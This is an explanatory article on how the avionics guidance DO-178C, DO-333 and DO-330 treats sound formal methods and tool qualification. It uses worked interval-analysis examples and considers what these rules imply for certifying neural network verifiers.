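# Soundness and tool qualification for formal methods in certified avionics, and what they imply for neural network verifiers

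## How airborne software is approved and where formal proof enters

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software, or a model of it, has a stated property. Civil aviation has written guidance on when such a proof may replace some of the reviews and tests that airborne software would otherwise need. Most of that guidance is in two documents that accompany DO-178C, the main guidance for approving airborne software. DO-333 covers formal methods, and DO-330 covers tool qualification, the process that justifies relying on a software tool's output when nobody checks it.

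Neural network verifiers are a newer kind of program that tries to prove properties of trained neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) lists collision avoidance, voice control and image-based taxiing, takeoff and landing among the aviation uses that make machine-learned software attractive. A manufacturer that wanted to use a proof to help get such a function approved would have to convince the same authorities, and would naturally start with the existing guidance on proofs.

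### Who approves the software

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which a certification authority issues after determining that the design complies with airworthiness requirements. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both approve software as part of an aircraft, engine, propeller or item of equipment.

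The US airworthiness regulations barely mention software. The detailed guidance is in DO-178C, a standard written jointly by RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, where it is numbered ED-12C. DO-178C isn't law, but it has official standing through an advisory circular, a document in which the FAA tells applicants what it will accept. The current circular is *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), usually called AC 20-115D. It describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations. Applicants may propose another means, but those who choose to use the circular must follow it in all applicable respects.

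The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), is more explicit about what it requires of alternative methods. An alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for each product. The two texts are nearly identical in technical content. Aviation Today (2017) reported that they followed two years of joint work by the authorities and industry.

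These documents change slowly. RTCA issued DO-178C in December 2011, and the FAA recognised it in July 2013 with an earlier circular, *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). In a June status report, the FAA (2026) lists AC 20-115E as a planned successor to the 2017 circular and ties it to DO-395, an unfinished supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

### Software levels, objectives and credit

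The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the software level, a letter from A to E. Engineers determine the level in the safety assessment of the whole system, based on the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
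| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of margin or some extra crew workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"Independence" here means that the person who verifies an item did not write it. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, and much of the extra rigour at level A comes from requiring independence for more of them. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a set of slides by an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes level E as "OK to use Windows".

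An objective in DO-178C states what the applicant must achieve, but not how. For example, one objective is that the detailed requirements comply with the more general ones above them. The applicant chooses an activity that will establish this and describes it in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which the authority sees early on. The applicant then carries out the activity and keeps the evidence. Because the applicant chooses the activity, the structure of DO-178C does not rule out a mathematical proof that establishes the objective at least as well as a review meeting would.

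An applicant earns certification credit when the authority accepts that a piece of evidence satisfies a named objective. Cofer notes that an authority can grant credit for the use of a tool only within a project that requires approval. An applicant therefore cannot earn credit for a method or program in general, and a claim of credit has to name the objective, the evidence and the project.

Cofer describes DO-178C as primarily a design assurance document, meaning that its purpose is to show that the software implements its requirements and does nothing else. The system-level safety process is mostly responsible for establishing whether those requirements make for a safe aircraft.

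### From system requirements to executable code

The objectives cover a chain of steps, each of which turns a description of the software into a more concrete one. The clearest public account is *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a May 2010 conference paper by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the committee that drafted DO-333.

Systems engineers give the software team the system requirements. The software team uses these to develop high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. During design, the team turns the high-level requirements into a software architecture (the components and how they interact) and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler and linker turn it into executable object code, the binary that the team loads into the aircraft's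 target computer.

Cofer illustrates these steps with a flight guidance system whose requirements include that exactly one mode is active. For the lateral modes, which steer the aircraft left and right, the detailed design specifies what happens when each becomes active. For example, when the system enters heading mode, the logic sends a "deactivate" signal to the roll, navigation, approach and go-around modes. The source code must implement that signalling, and the binary must behave as the source code prescribes. A mistake at any of these steps could leave two modes active at once.

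DO-178C attaches verification objectives to the output of every step. Some concern the output alone, such as whether the requirements are consistent with one another. Others require comparing the output with what it was developed from.

| Output of the step | Usual means | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Review and analysis | They comply with the system requirements and trace to them; they are accurate, consistent and verifiable, fit the target computer and follow the project's standards; their algorithms are accurate |
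| Software architecture | Review and analysis | It is consistent, fits the high-level requirements and the target computer, is verifiable, follows standards, and keeps separated parts of the software separate |
| Low-level requirements | Review and analysis | The same qualities as for high-level requirements, with compliance and tracing now to the high-level requirements |
| Source code | Review and analysis | It complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture; it traces to the low-level requirements; it is accurate, consistent and verifiable and follows standards |
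| Executable object code | Test | It complies with the high-level and low-level requirements, copes robustly with abnormal inputs, and fits the target computer |

In the middle column, a review is a qualitative judgement, typically made by an engineer reading a document against a checklist. An analysis is repeatable, so a second person following the same procedure should get the same result. A test runs the executable code. Brown and colleagues stress that testing under DO-178 always starts from the requirements, so engineers write test cases for what the software should do, both in its normal range and under abnormal conditions.

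The team also needs to know when it has tested enough. DO-178 addresses this with a further layer, which the committee members call "verification of verification". The applicant first checks that every requirement has test cases, then performs structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. The coverage criteria get stricter with the software level. Code that no test reached suggests a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be active in the product. Structural coverage measures testing and has no direct meaning for a proof, so the committee had to find a substitute for it when writing DO-333.

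Urban and Miné put the cost of verifying avionics software by test campaigns and reviews at more than half the cost of developing it. Moreover, no finite set of tests can in general establish that something always or never happens. Manufacturers thus had economic and technical reasons to want credit for proofs.

### How formal methods entered the guidance

DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, published in 1992, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative method. An applicant could use a proof, but had no agreed list of what the proof would have to show. Under the 2017 circular, the FAA still lets companies use their DO-178B processes for new software, but if those processes involve formal methods, the FAA must have evaluated and accepted them on an earlier certified project. The guidance behind them might be only an issue paper, which records how the authority and an applicant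 settled a particular question.

By the 2000s the tools had improved, and some manufacturers had practical experience with them. In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee, SC-205/WG-71, to revise DO-178B. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the sponsors believed DO-178B already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and they wanted it updated "without raising the bar". That wish bears on how much the committee was prepared to demand of the people who build proof tools.

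The committee left most of the core text alone and put the newer techniques into supplements. A supplement adds to, changes or replaces objectives and activities of DO-178C for one technique, and an applicant cannot use it without the core document. There are three of them:

- DO-331, for model-based development
- DO-332, for object-oriented technology
- DO-333, for formal methods

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model must have a mathematically defined syntax and semantics, so that every statement in it has exactly one meaning. Source code in a suitable language can serve as the model. The analysis is mathematical reasoning about the model, and it counts only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it may not. AdaCore, which sells tools for this market, says in *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* that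 the main innovation of DO-333 was to let formal analysis replace some categories of tests. Replacing reviews with analysis was a smaller step, since DO-178 already allowed analyses there.

In the 2010 draft that Brown and colleagues describe, tool qualification was to be a fourth supplement, but it came out as DO-330, a stand-alone document with its own objectives. People can also apply it to ground systems, airborne hardware and other industries. Tools also needed qualification under DO-178B, but the guidance was much shorter and was part of the core text. DO-178C now specifies when a tool needs qualification and how strict the qualification must be, and DO-330 sets out how to do it.

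DO-333 covers the method of proof and DO-330 covers the program that runs it, so an applicant who uses a proof tool may well have to satisfy both.

### Three families of formal analysis

Brown and colleagues sort formal analyses into deductive methods such as theorem proving, model checking, and abstract interpretation.

In theorem proving, a person specifies in a logical language what a program should do, and a tool derives mathematical statements that together imply the program does it. An automatic solver, or a person using an interactive proof assistant, then proves those statements. The technique can handle rich properties but often needs human help. Urban and Miné relay one industrial use in avionics, where individual C functions were proved to meet their specifications. The solver proved 95% of the statements by itself, and engineers had to step in for the rest. A finished proof is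 usually easy to check, even when it was hard to find.

Model checking explores every state that a model can reach and looks for one that violates the property. For the flight guidance logic, a model checker would work through all possible sequences of button presses and sensor events to see whether two lateral modes can ever be active together. If they can, the tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the fault, which makes debugging much easier. The number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables, so engineers often have to simplify the model. The result then holds for the simplified model but may not hold for the system.

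Abstract interpretation is a theory of approximation that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. A tool might track an interval that is certain to contain a variable's values, rather than the exact values. The resulting set of behaviours includes every real one, so if it contains no error, the program has none. Astrée, a tool that looks for run-time errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses, works this way and scales to C programs of a few million lines. Such a tool can raise false alarms, because its approximation may be too coarse to prove something that is true.

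By Rice's theorem, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A sound tool therefore has to give up some automation, restrict the programs it handles, or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

### What a neural network verifier takes in and returns

A neural network verifier applies the same kind of reasoning to a neural network instead of conventional software. Urban and Miné found that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning analyse networks after training, using logical solvers, optimisation or abstract interpretation.

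The verifier takes in two things. One is the trained network, which for this purpose is a fixed mathematical function *f* from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. The other is a property, normally a set *X* of inputs together with a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to establish that

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*.

For a collision avoidance network, *X* might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and dead ahead, and *Y* every output other than the advice "clear of conflict".

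The verifier then returns one of three answers. "Verified" means that it reports that it has proved the statement. A counterexample is an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. "Unknown" means that it found neither a proof nor a counterexample, perhaps because it ran out of time or its approximation was too coarse.

A toy network with one input shows how each answer can arise. Many networks use the function ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Let *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), with *x* between 0 and 2. A verifier that computes with intervals finds that the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *f*(*x*) lies between −1 and 2.

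- For the property *f*(*x*) ≤ 2, it answers "verified".
- For *f*(*x*) ≤ 0.5, the intervals prove nothing, but trying *x* = 1 gives an output of 1, which is a counterexample.
- For *f*(*x*) ≤ 1.5, the intervals again prove nothing and no search will find a counterexample, so the answer is "unknown".

The last property is true. The function equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and equals 1 from there on, so it never exceeds 1. The interval calculation fails to show this because it lets the two terms vary independently. A more precise method would prove the property by splitting the range at *x* = 1, but this takes more computation. In a network with thousands of such units, the number of possible splits becomes enormous.

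The three answers differ in how useful they are to an authority. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. "Unknown" provides no evidence either way, so the applicant has to find other evidence. "Verified" is the answer an applicant would want credit for, but it is the hardest to confirm independently because it covers more inputs than anyone could run. It could be false because the method's reasoning is wrong or because the program that implements the method has a bug. What would an authority need to know about the method and the program before it could rely on this answer?

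## What DO-333 means by a sound method

DO-333 deals mainly with the reasoning behind a "verified" answer. The applicant must show that the analysis method is sound, while tool qualification covers the program that runs it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people call both methods and tools "sound".

### The definition

As quoted in Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, paragraph FM.1.6.2 of DO-333 counts an analysis as formal only if it is sound, and a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". AbsInt, which sells Astrée, gives the same wording on its page *Relation to safety standards*. The 2010 paper by Brown and colleagues instead has "when it may not be true", and Cofer still used that version in 2015.

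It helps to write soundness as an implication, next to completeness, with which people often confuse it:

- Soundness: if the method answers "verified", then the property is true.
- Completeness: if the property is true, then the method answers "verified", and if the property is false, the method reports a violation.

Soundness runs from the answer to the truth, and completeness runs from the truth to the answer. The possible combinations are as follows.

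| Answer | The property is true | The property is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified" | Correct | Unsound |
| "Violation" | False alarm | Correct |
| "Unknown" | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

DO-333's definition excludes only the cell marked "unsound". Developers of bug-finding tools call that outcome a false negative, meaning a defect the tool did not report. *CodeHawk Sound Static Analysis through Customization* (Sipma, 2009) explains "sound" as the goal of having no false negatives.

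A false alarm costs effort. Suppose an analyser warns that a program might divide by zero, when in fact the divisor can never be zero. An engineer has to spend an afternoon working this out and writing down why, or has to add a check that the program didn't need. The aircraft is no less safe as a result. A wrong "verified" is much worse, because the applicant may have used that answer to drop the review or test that would have found the fault. (False alarms could still do some harm indirectly, if there are so many that engineers start dismissing genuine ones.)

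An "unknown" result is also harmless, but it earns no credit, because an inconclusive analysis is not evidence that the software meets an objective. A method that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. According to AbsInt, paragraph FM.6.2.1 also requires a method to be appropriate for the objective at hand, and such a method would never meet that requirement.

DO-333 demands soundness but not completeness. A completeness requirement would have excluded Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation that had helped make formal methods credible in aviation. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues) explains that such a tool always stops and is always sound, so by Rice's theorem it must be inconclusive on infinitely many programs.

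Bertrane and colleagues give a simple example of how an analysis can be inconclusive. Suppose an analysis records which states a program can reach but discards the order in which it reaches them, to keep the analysis computationally feasible. If the program can't reach one of two states, A and B, the analysis can still settle some questions about them. But if the program can reach both, the only correct answer to whether A always comes before B is "I don't know", because the analysis no longer has the order.

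### An interval calculation and a checker that samples

A small calculation shows which methods meet the definition. Let *y* = *x*·*x* − *x*, where *x* can be any number from 0 to 1. The value of *y* is 0 at both ends and falls to a minimum of −0.25 at *x* = 0.5, so its true range is [−0.25, 0].

Interval analysis, the range-tracking form of abstract interpretation, takes three steps here:

1. *x* lies in [0, 1], so *x*·*x* lies in [0, 1].
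2. −*x* lies in [−1, 0].
3. Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends puts *y* in [−1, 1].

The result always contains the true range because each step keeps every value that could occur. But it is much too wide because, as with the toy network, the calculation lets the two terms vary independently.

By contrast, a checker that evaluates *y* only at the two endpoints gets 0 both times and reports "verified" for any claim that 0 satisfies.

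| Claim | Truth | Interval analysis | Endpoint checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* ≥ −1.5 | True | Verified | Verified |
| *y* ≤ 0.5 | True | Unknown | Verified |
| *y* ≥ 0 | False | Unknown | Verified |

DO-333 excludes the endpoint checker because it asserts that *y* is at least 0, which is false at every point strictly between 0 and 1. The checker would still beat interval analysis on a benchmark that counted correct answers, because it answers all three questions and gets two right, whereas interval analysis settles only one.

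More computing time can let interval analysis prove more true claims, but it doesn't make the endpoint checker sound. If an engineer cuts the range of *x* in half, the same three steps put *y* in [−0.5, 0.25] on the left half and in [−0.75, 0.5] on the right half. Together these prove the true claim that *y* is at most 0.5, which the first attempt could not prove. Giving the endpoint checker a third sample at *x* = 0.5 would expose its mistake here, but some other function could dip between the sample points, even with a million of them. Cousot (2010), in slides for a visit to Rockwell Collins, says that testing even many cases is "not a verification".

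The checker's answer on *y* ≤ 0.5 shows how the two wordings of the definition differ. The answer is true, so it does not violate "when it is not true". But the checker sampled only two points, which could not rule out a larger value elsewhere. It violated the 2010 wording by asserting something that, given what it had established, might not have been true. Both wordings still exclude this checker, because "never" covers every question it could be asked and its answer on *y* ≥ 0 is wrong. Still, the 2010 wording seems closer to what an authority needs, which is a correct answer that the analysis justifies.

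Bounded model checking can fail to meet the definition in much the same way as the endpoint checker, because it explores only what can happen within a fixed number of steps rather than every reachable state. This limit means it needs far less computation and makes it very good at finding bugs.

If a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step, a model checker with a bound of 50 steps will find no violation of the property that the counter never exceeds 100. A report that the property holds would be false, because the counter reaches 101 at step 101. The analysis is sound if it reports only that no violation occurs in the first 50 steps.

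An applicant can get from the narrow claim to the general one in several ways. If the counter went back to 0 after reaching 9, 50 steps would be more than enough to visit every possible state, and an applicant who demonstrated this would have a full proof. The analyst can also use induction, showing that the first *k* states are all good and that any *k* good states in a row must lead to another good one. An applicant might also argue that the system never runs for more than 50 steps before it restarts, but that assumption would need its own justification. So whether bounded model checking counts as formal analysis under DO-333 seems to depend on what the applicant uses it to claim.

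### What the applicant has to justify

DO-178C's usual objectives concern the software. When formal analysis provides the evidence, Brown and colleagues describe three further objectives that concern the method.

DO-333 requires every notation used in the analysis to have a precise, unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and semantics. Without these, there is no definite answer to whether a property is true, so a method's claims about it cannot be sound. Chapman, a software engineer who has worked with formal languages for many years, points out that if a piece of code has exactly one meaning, all verification tools should give the same results for it, apart from false alarms. As a counterexample, he suggests running two or more tools that check MISRA C, a set of coding rules for C, and seeing how far their results differ.

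The main DO-333 objective here is that the applicant justifies the soundness of each formal analysis method. The justification depends on the kind of analysis. For abstract interpretation, it mainly has to show that the approximation never leaves out a behaviour, however rare. Bertrane and colleagues use floating-point arithmetic as an example. Computers round the results of floating-point operations, and the direction of rounding depends on the machine's settings. If the settings are unknown, the analysis has to allow for the worst case at every operation.

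For model checking, the doubtful step is often the one from the program to the finite model, and Cousot's 2010 slides warn that the two may differ. For theorem proving, Joyce (2011), who sat on the subgroup that drafted the supplement, lists the axioms added to the pure formalism as a separate place where soundness can be lost (*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*). For example, a user might add the axiom that every integer is smaller than the next one, which is true in mathematics but false on a computer whose integers wrap around to a negative number when they get too large. Every step of a proof that relies on this axiom can be valid and the conclusion can still be false of the program.

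The remaining objective requires the applicant to describe and justify all assumptions. Brown and colleagues mention assumptions about the target computer and data range limits. In the worked example, the assumption is that *x* stays between 0 and 1. If a faulty sensor delivers *x* = 2, then *y* is 2, well outside the range that interval analysis computed. The analysis's conclusion no longer applies, although the method is still sound.

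An analyst can sometimes avoid an assumption by allowing for more cases than will ever occur. Bertrane and colleagues describe doing this for an input such as a voltage, where the analysis can use the largest value the hardware register can hold as the bound. The analysis then doesn't depend on how the sensor behaves, but it has to cover a wider range and will probably raise more false alarms.

Assumptions also have to be compatible with one another. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover given two conflicting assumptions can prove whatever its user asks. The user might not notice the problem, because the proof appears to succeed. Brown and colleagues require engineers to resolve any inconsistency in a set of formal statements before analyzing it further. Chapman adds that customers should ask which assumptions the tool's vendor has made on their behalf.

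### From the informal requirement to the formal statement

The tool proves a formal statement, but the aircraft requirement it is meant to represent is usually written in English. DO-333 therefore requires the applicant to show, through review or analysis, that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal requirement.

According to the supplement, which Joyce quotes, a representation is conservative if whatever is true of it is always true of the thing it represents. It may leave out detail or make the results pessimistic, but it never makes them unsound.

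Joyce illustrates this with a controller that switches a power source on and off in response to three inputs. He compares two ways an engineer could simplify the model by leaving out one of the inputs. Both models imply that once the power is on, it stays on until the "off" input arrives, which is true of the real controller. But one of them also implies that once the power is off, it stays off until the next "on" input. This is false, because the omitted input can turn the power back on. That model contains no logical error, and a sound method would still prove the false statement from it.

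A formal property of a neural network is conservative if its input set contains at least every situation that the requirement covers and its set of acceptable outputs contains only outputs that the requirement allows. Suppose a requirement concerns aircraft that are "close", by which its writer meant within a kilometre, and an engineer formalises this as within 500 metres. A verifier could correctly prove the formal statement even though the network gives dangerous advice at 800 metres.

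No proof can close this gap completely, because the English sentence has no mathematical semantics. Somebody has to read both versions and judge. Brown and colleagues concede that this may be difficult when the two are very different, and Joyce found it unclear what an authority would accept as a demonstration. He also notes that people often build deliberately non-conservative models, and that these are useful for finding problems. Such models are therefore worth using during development, but they can't support a claim that problems are absent.

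According to DO-333, as quoted by AbsInt, formal methods give comprehensive assurance only for the aspects that the model formalises. For example, the interval calculation bounds the value of *y*, but not the time the aircraft's computer takes to calculate it.

### Why the demand falls on the method

Suppose a programmer writes a tool for interval analysis and gets subtraction wrong. The correct rule for subtracting [*c*, *d*] from [*a*, *b*] gives the range from the smallest possible difference to the largest, [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]. The programmer instead subtracts lower end from lower end and upper end from upper end, which gives [*a* − *c*, *b* − *d*]. For *x*·*x* − *x*, the tool computes [0 − 0, 1 − 1], or [0, 0], and reports that *y* is at least 0.

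This is the same false claim that the endpoint checker produced. Interval analysis is still a sound method, but the tool is unsound. Less obvious bugs can also make a tool unsound, including careless rounding in its own arithmetic, which matters a great deal for neural network verifiers.

DO-333's soundness objective applies to the underlying method and does not cover a programmer's mistake in the tool. Slides by Cofer, who was also on the subgroup, say that DO-333 requires soundness of the method and add, "Not soundness of the tool!" Joyce gives an excerpt from FM.1.6.2 that supports this reading, because it refers readers to the tool qualification guidance for any tool that supports the analysis. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the same division, with evidence of logical soundness for the method and separate qualification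 for the tools.

The DO-333 definition refers to a method, so Cofer's reading fits it better than one that applies soundness to tools. Still, Joyce's own list of the things whose soundness is in question includes the software tools, and Chapman paraphrases the definition as being about "tools that you can trust". Reading the definition this way is natural, because a method is relied on for an aircraft only when a program has carried it out.

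Cofer explains the division by saying that the committee did not want to "raise the bar" and so discourage the use of proof tools. Researchers in formal methods tend to think that a proof tool needs very strong assurance, perhaps a proof of its own correctness, but aviation requires less of verification tools than they imagine. If the committee had imposed the researchers' standard on proof tools alone, an applicant would have faced a heavier burden for using a proof tool than for using an ordinary test tool, and might well have stuck with testing.

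There also seems to be a practical reason for it, although Cofer's slides do not give one. Many tools can share one published proof of a method's soundness. Methods also change rarely, so the proof stays current much longer than evidence about programs, which change with every release.

Cofer says that applicants typically offer peer-reviewed academic papers as evidence that a method is sound. Vendors help provide this evidence. For example, MathWorks' *Achieving Tool Qualification in DO-178C Certification Process using Model-Based Design* describes a kit that contains references for the soundness of its formal techniques, along with the plans and test cases for qualifying the tools.

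This evidence is probably as strong as can be expected for a well-established method such as interval analysis, since many people have checked the mathematics over several decades. It is weaker for a recent method supported by only one or two papers. A paper's proof also applies only to the algorithm it describes, and a commercial tool may use a variant with extra shortcuts. Joyce raised both difficulties in 2011. He asked what an applicant should give an authority as objective evidence of soundness, and how to identify a particular approach to theorem proving accurately enough to know which approach the evidence covers.

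*Qualification of Formal Methods Tools*, a conference abstract, observes that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well. An engineer who can't follow a published soundness proof has to rely on a journal or conference having accepted it, which is a much weaker reason for confidence than having checked the proof.

### Soundness cases

Chapman proposes that vendors go further and present a "soundness case" explaining why customers should trust the tool. It would include the vendor's assumptions, the tool's past defects and what the vendor did about them, a reference to the underlying mathematics, and the lack of evidence against the tool.

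Applicants already supply more or less the same reference to the mathematics, and the list of assumptions would help them meet DO-333's objective on assumptions. The defect history and the lack of counter-evidence go further, because they concern the program. From a history of a tool's wrong "verified" answers, with the cause of each, an authority could learn a good deal that it could not learn from any paper on the method.

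Chapman is motivated partly by his view that the wrong tools have succeeded in the market. By his account, almost all the best-known static verification tools are unsound for any non-trivial property. Cousot (2021) makes a similar point in *Abstract interpretation*, listing incorrect proofs among the ways of coping with undecidability and giving Coverity, a commercial bug finder, as the example. These tools find bugs, and customers evidently like them. But a customer who sees only a short list of defects cannot tell whether the tool has ruled out all others or ended its search without doing so.

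Chapman accepts that a formal proof of a whole tool may be too hard, and suggests a "social proof" instead. When the tool reports that the code has no defects of some class, the engineers are treating it "as-if sound" if they no longer look for such defects in later reviews and tests, and never find one.

This reasonably describes how engineers come to trust a tool, but it is less convincing as evidence. Engineers who have stopped looking for a class of defect are unlikely to find one that the tool missed, so if the answer to the first question is no, the answer to the second means little. The record would be much stronger evidence if it came from projects that had kept testing for those defects. Chapman recognizes that the vendor would still have to convince the customer and the regulator that the evidence is trustworthy.

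In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai apply a similar idea to individual results. They write the reasoning behind a formal tool as a template for part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Software then fills in the template with data from a particular run. This suits aviation somewhat better than a vendor's general soundness case, because an authority always decides whether to grant credit for specific evidence in a specific project. The vendor's case could still supply some of the material.

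The most direct attempt to connect soundness with qualification is a study that Kestrel Technology, the company behind CodeHawk, led for NASA between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, and that NASA, encouraged by the FAA, wanted to know whether it was feasible. In their final report, published in February 2017, Bush, Oglesby and colleagues describe how they assessed the theoretical soundness issues that might affect qualification for three categories of these tools, simulated the qualification of two actual tool sets, and investigated how to reduce the risk when a project chains several tools together.

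DO-333 separates the soundness of a method from the qualification of the tool that implements it, but the soundness assessment allows that the theory behind a tool may affect its qualification. Bounded model checking shows why this makes sense. Suppose a tool's requirements state that it shall report "property holds" whenever it finds no violation within 50 steps. The tool could implement these requirements without bugs and pass every test against them, yet still wrongly report that a counter never exceeds 100 when the counter first does so after step 50.

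## Which verification objectives a proof can satisfy

Applicants claim credit for a sound method separately for each objective, and they can choose how many objectives to use it for. Brown and colleagues expect some applicants to use formal methods for a few objectives and others to make them the main source of evidence. The usual DO-178C guidance applies to any requirement that the applicant has not formalised. An applicant who writes requirements in a formal notation but verifies them by ordinary review doesn't have to comply with DO-333.

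How much review or testing a proof can replace depends mostly on the development step. A proof can replace much of the review of requirements, design and source code, but only part of the testing of the executable code.

### Requirements, design and source code

DO-178C already accepts analysis at these steps, so the committee left the objectives unchanged and only added conditions on the method. Brown and colleagues describe how a formal analysis could meet each objective.

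| Objective | How formal analysis can meet it |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the step above | Prove that the output of the step satisfies its input, when both are formal |
| Accuracy | Use a notation in which each statement has exactly one meaning |
| Consistency | Check that the statements do not conflict |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Look for conflicts with a formal description of the computer |
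| Verifiability | Express the requirement in the planned notation, which is itself evidence that someone can verify it |
| Conformance to standards | Run a syntax checker, and perhaps a checker that limits complexity |
| Traceability | Prove that the outputs fully satisfy the inputs, and that each output is necessary for some input |
| Accuracy of algorithms | Prove properties of a formal model of the algorithm |

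Human reviewers still have to check that each formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal requirement, and that the documents follow any standard that a program cannot check. They also have to review every derived requirement, which is one the software team adds without a corresponding higher-level requirement. For example, a flight guidance design might ignore any button press shorter than 50 milliseconds, because worn switches can send false signals. If no higher-level requirement mentions this, there is nothing to prove it against, so a person has to judge whether it is correct and justified.

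A proof that one level complies with another also requires both to be stated formally, and the higher-level requirements often aren't. Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus writes its high-level requirements informally even where it proves the low-level ones. Proof is therefore most naturally used to show that source code complies with low-level requirements.

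In SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with its own proof tool, the engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract on a function. The contract has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the outputs. The tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the postcondition for every input that the precondition allows.

An appendix to DO-333 contains a worked example of a routine that checks whether every word in a zone of flash memory holds the hexadecimal value FF. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* reworks the example in SPARK. The postcondition requires the routine to return "OK" if every word holds FF, and "not OK" with a failure code otherwise. The zone in AdaCore's version has 1,024 words of 32 bits each, so it has 2 to the power of 32,768 possible contents. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction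 of these, but the SPARK tool proves the postcondition for all of them.

Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, claims that contracts like this one satisfy three objectives for low-level requirements: accuracy and consistency, verifiability, and conformance to standards. He also claims all six of the main objectives for source code. AdaCore's guide lists only four of those six. It leaves out conformance to standards and traceability, although it calls traceability "implicit" when the contract is attached to the function. Moy manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, so both lists come from the vendor, and the shorter one seems the safer starting point for an applicant.

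A contract can also state which data a function reads and writes, and which inputs each output depends on. The tool can check these statements against the code, which provides evidence that the code complies with that part of the architecture. According to Brown and colleagues, engineers can analyse the architecture independently of the low-level requirements. An applicant could therefore claim some credit for compliance with the architecture without formalising what the functions compute.

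### Why testing on the target remains mandatory

DO-178B treated testing as the only means of verifying executable object code, and Brown and colleagues call this the biggest challenge they faced in writing guidance. Their draft allowed formal analysis to replace tests of some properties, such as a program's maximum running time or stack memory use. An applicant could also use formal analysis to show that the code complies with its requirements. But testing remained mandatory and the primary means of verification at this level.

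AdaCore's version of the flash memory routine represents the flash as an ordinary array and comments out the lines that would tie the array to real hardware. The proof therefore assumes that reading the array gives the contents of the flash. If an engineer later maps the array to the wrong address, the routine will check the wrong memory and the proof will still be valid. A test on the aircraft's computer with a deliberately corrupted flash would probably reveal the mistake at once.

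A formal analysis covers only what its model includes, and a complete formal model of a processor, its devices and their timing is rarely available. This is one reason Airbus verifies integration by testing, which covers timing and hardware-related properties. According to the DO-333 example, which AdaCore quotes, "functional tests are always required to establish correctness of the overall system."

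Brown and colleagues write that replacing all testing is not possible "at this time", a judgement about the tools of 2010 that could change as the tools improve. But they also write that testing will "always" remain mandatory, which is a policy that better tools alone would not change.

DO-333 lists its objectives in annex tables, one for each stage. The tables for requirements, design and source code all include extra objectives about the formal method, but Table FM.A-6, which covers the executable code, has none. An applicant who analyses the executable code formally and reads only that table could easily and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't need to be justified.

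The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) corrects this reading. The Forum is a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, and its topic papers are informational, not official guidance. The paper explains that the objectives for the executable code stay the same when the applicant uses formal methods, so Table FM.A-6 needs no additions. The extra conditions are in Table FM.A-7, which covers the verification of verification results. Objective FM-10 in that table applies whenever an applicant uses formal methods to verify the executable code against high-level or low-level requirements.

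AdaCore lists FM-10 in Table FM.A-7 as the objective that the formal method is correctly defined, justified and appropriate, which includes justifying its soundness. In the source code table, FM-10 is instead the objective that the formal analysis cases and procedures are correct, so a plan that claims credit under "FM-10" needs to name the table too.

### From source code to executable code

Most of the proofs described so far are about source code, but the aircraft runs a binary. Suppose the compiler mistranslates the loop in the flash memory routine so that it stops one word early. The source code and the proof are still correct, but the binary will not detect a fault in the last word.

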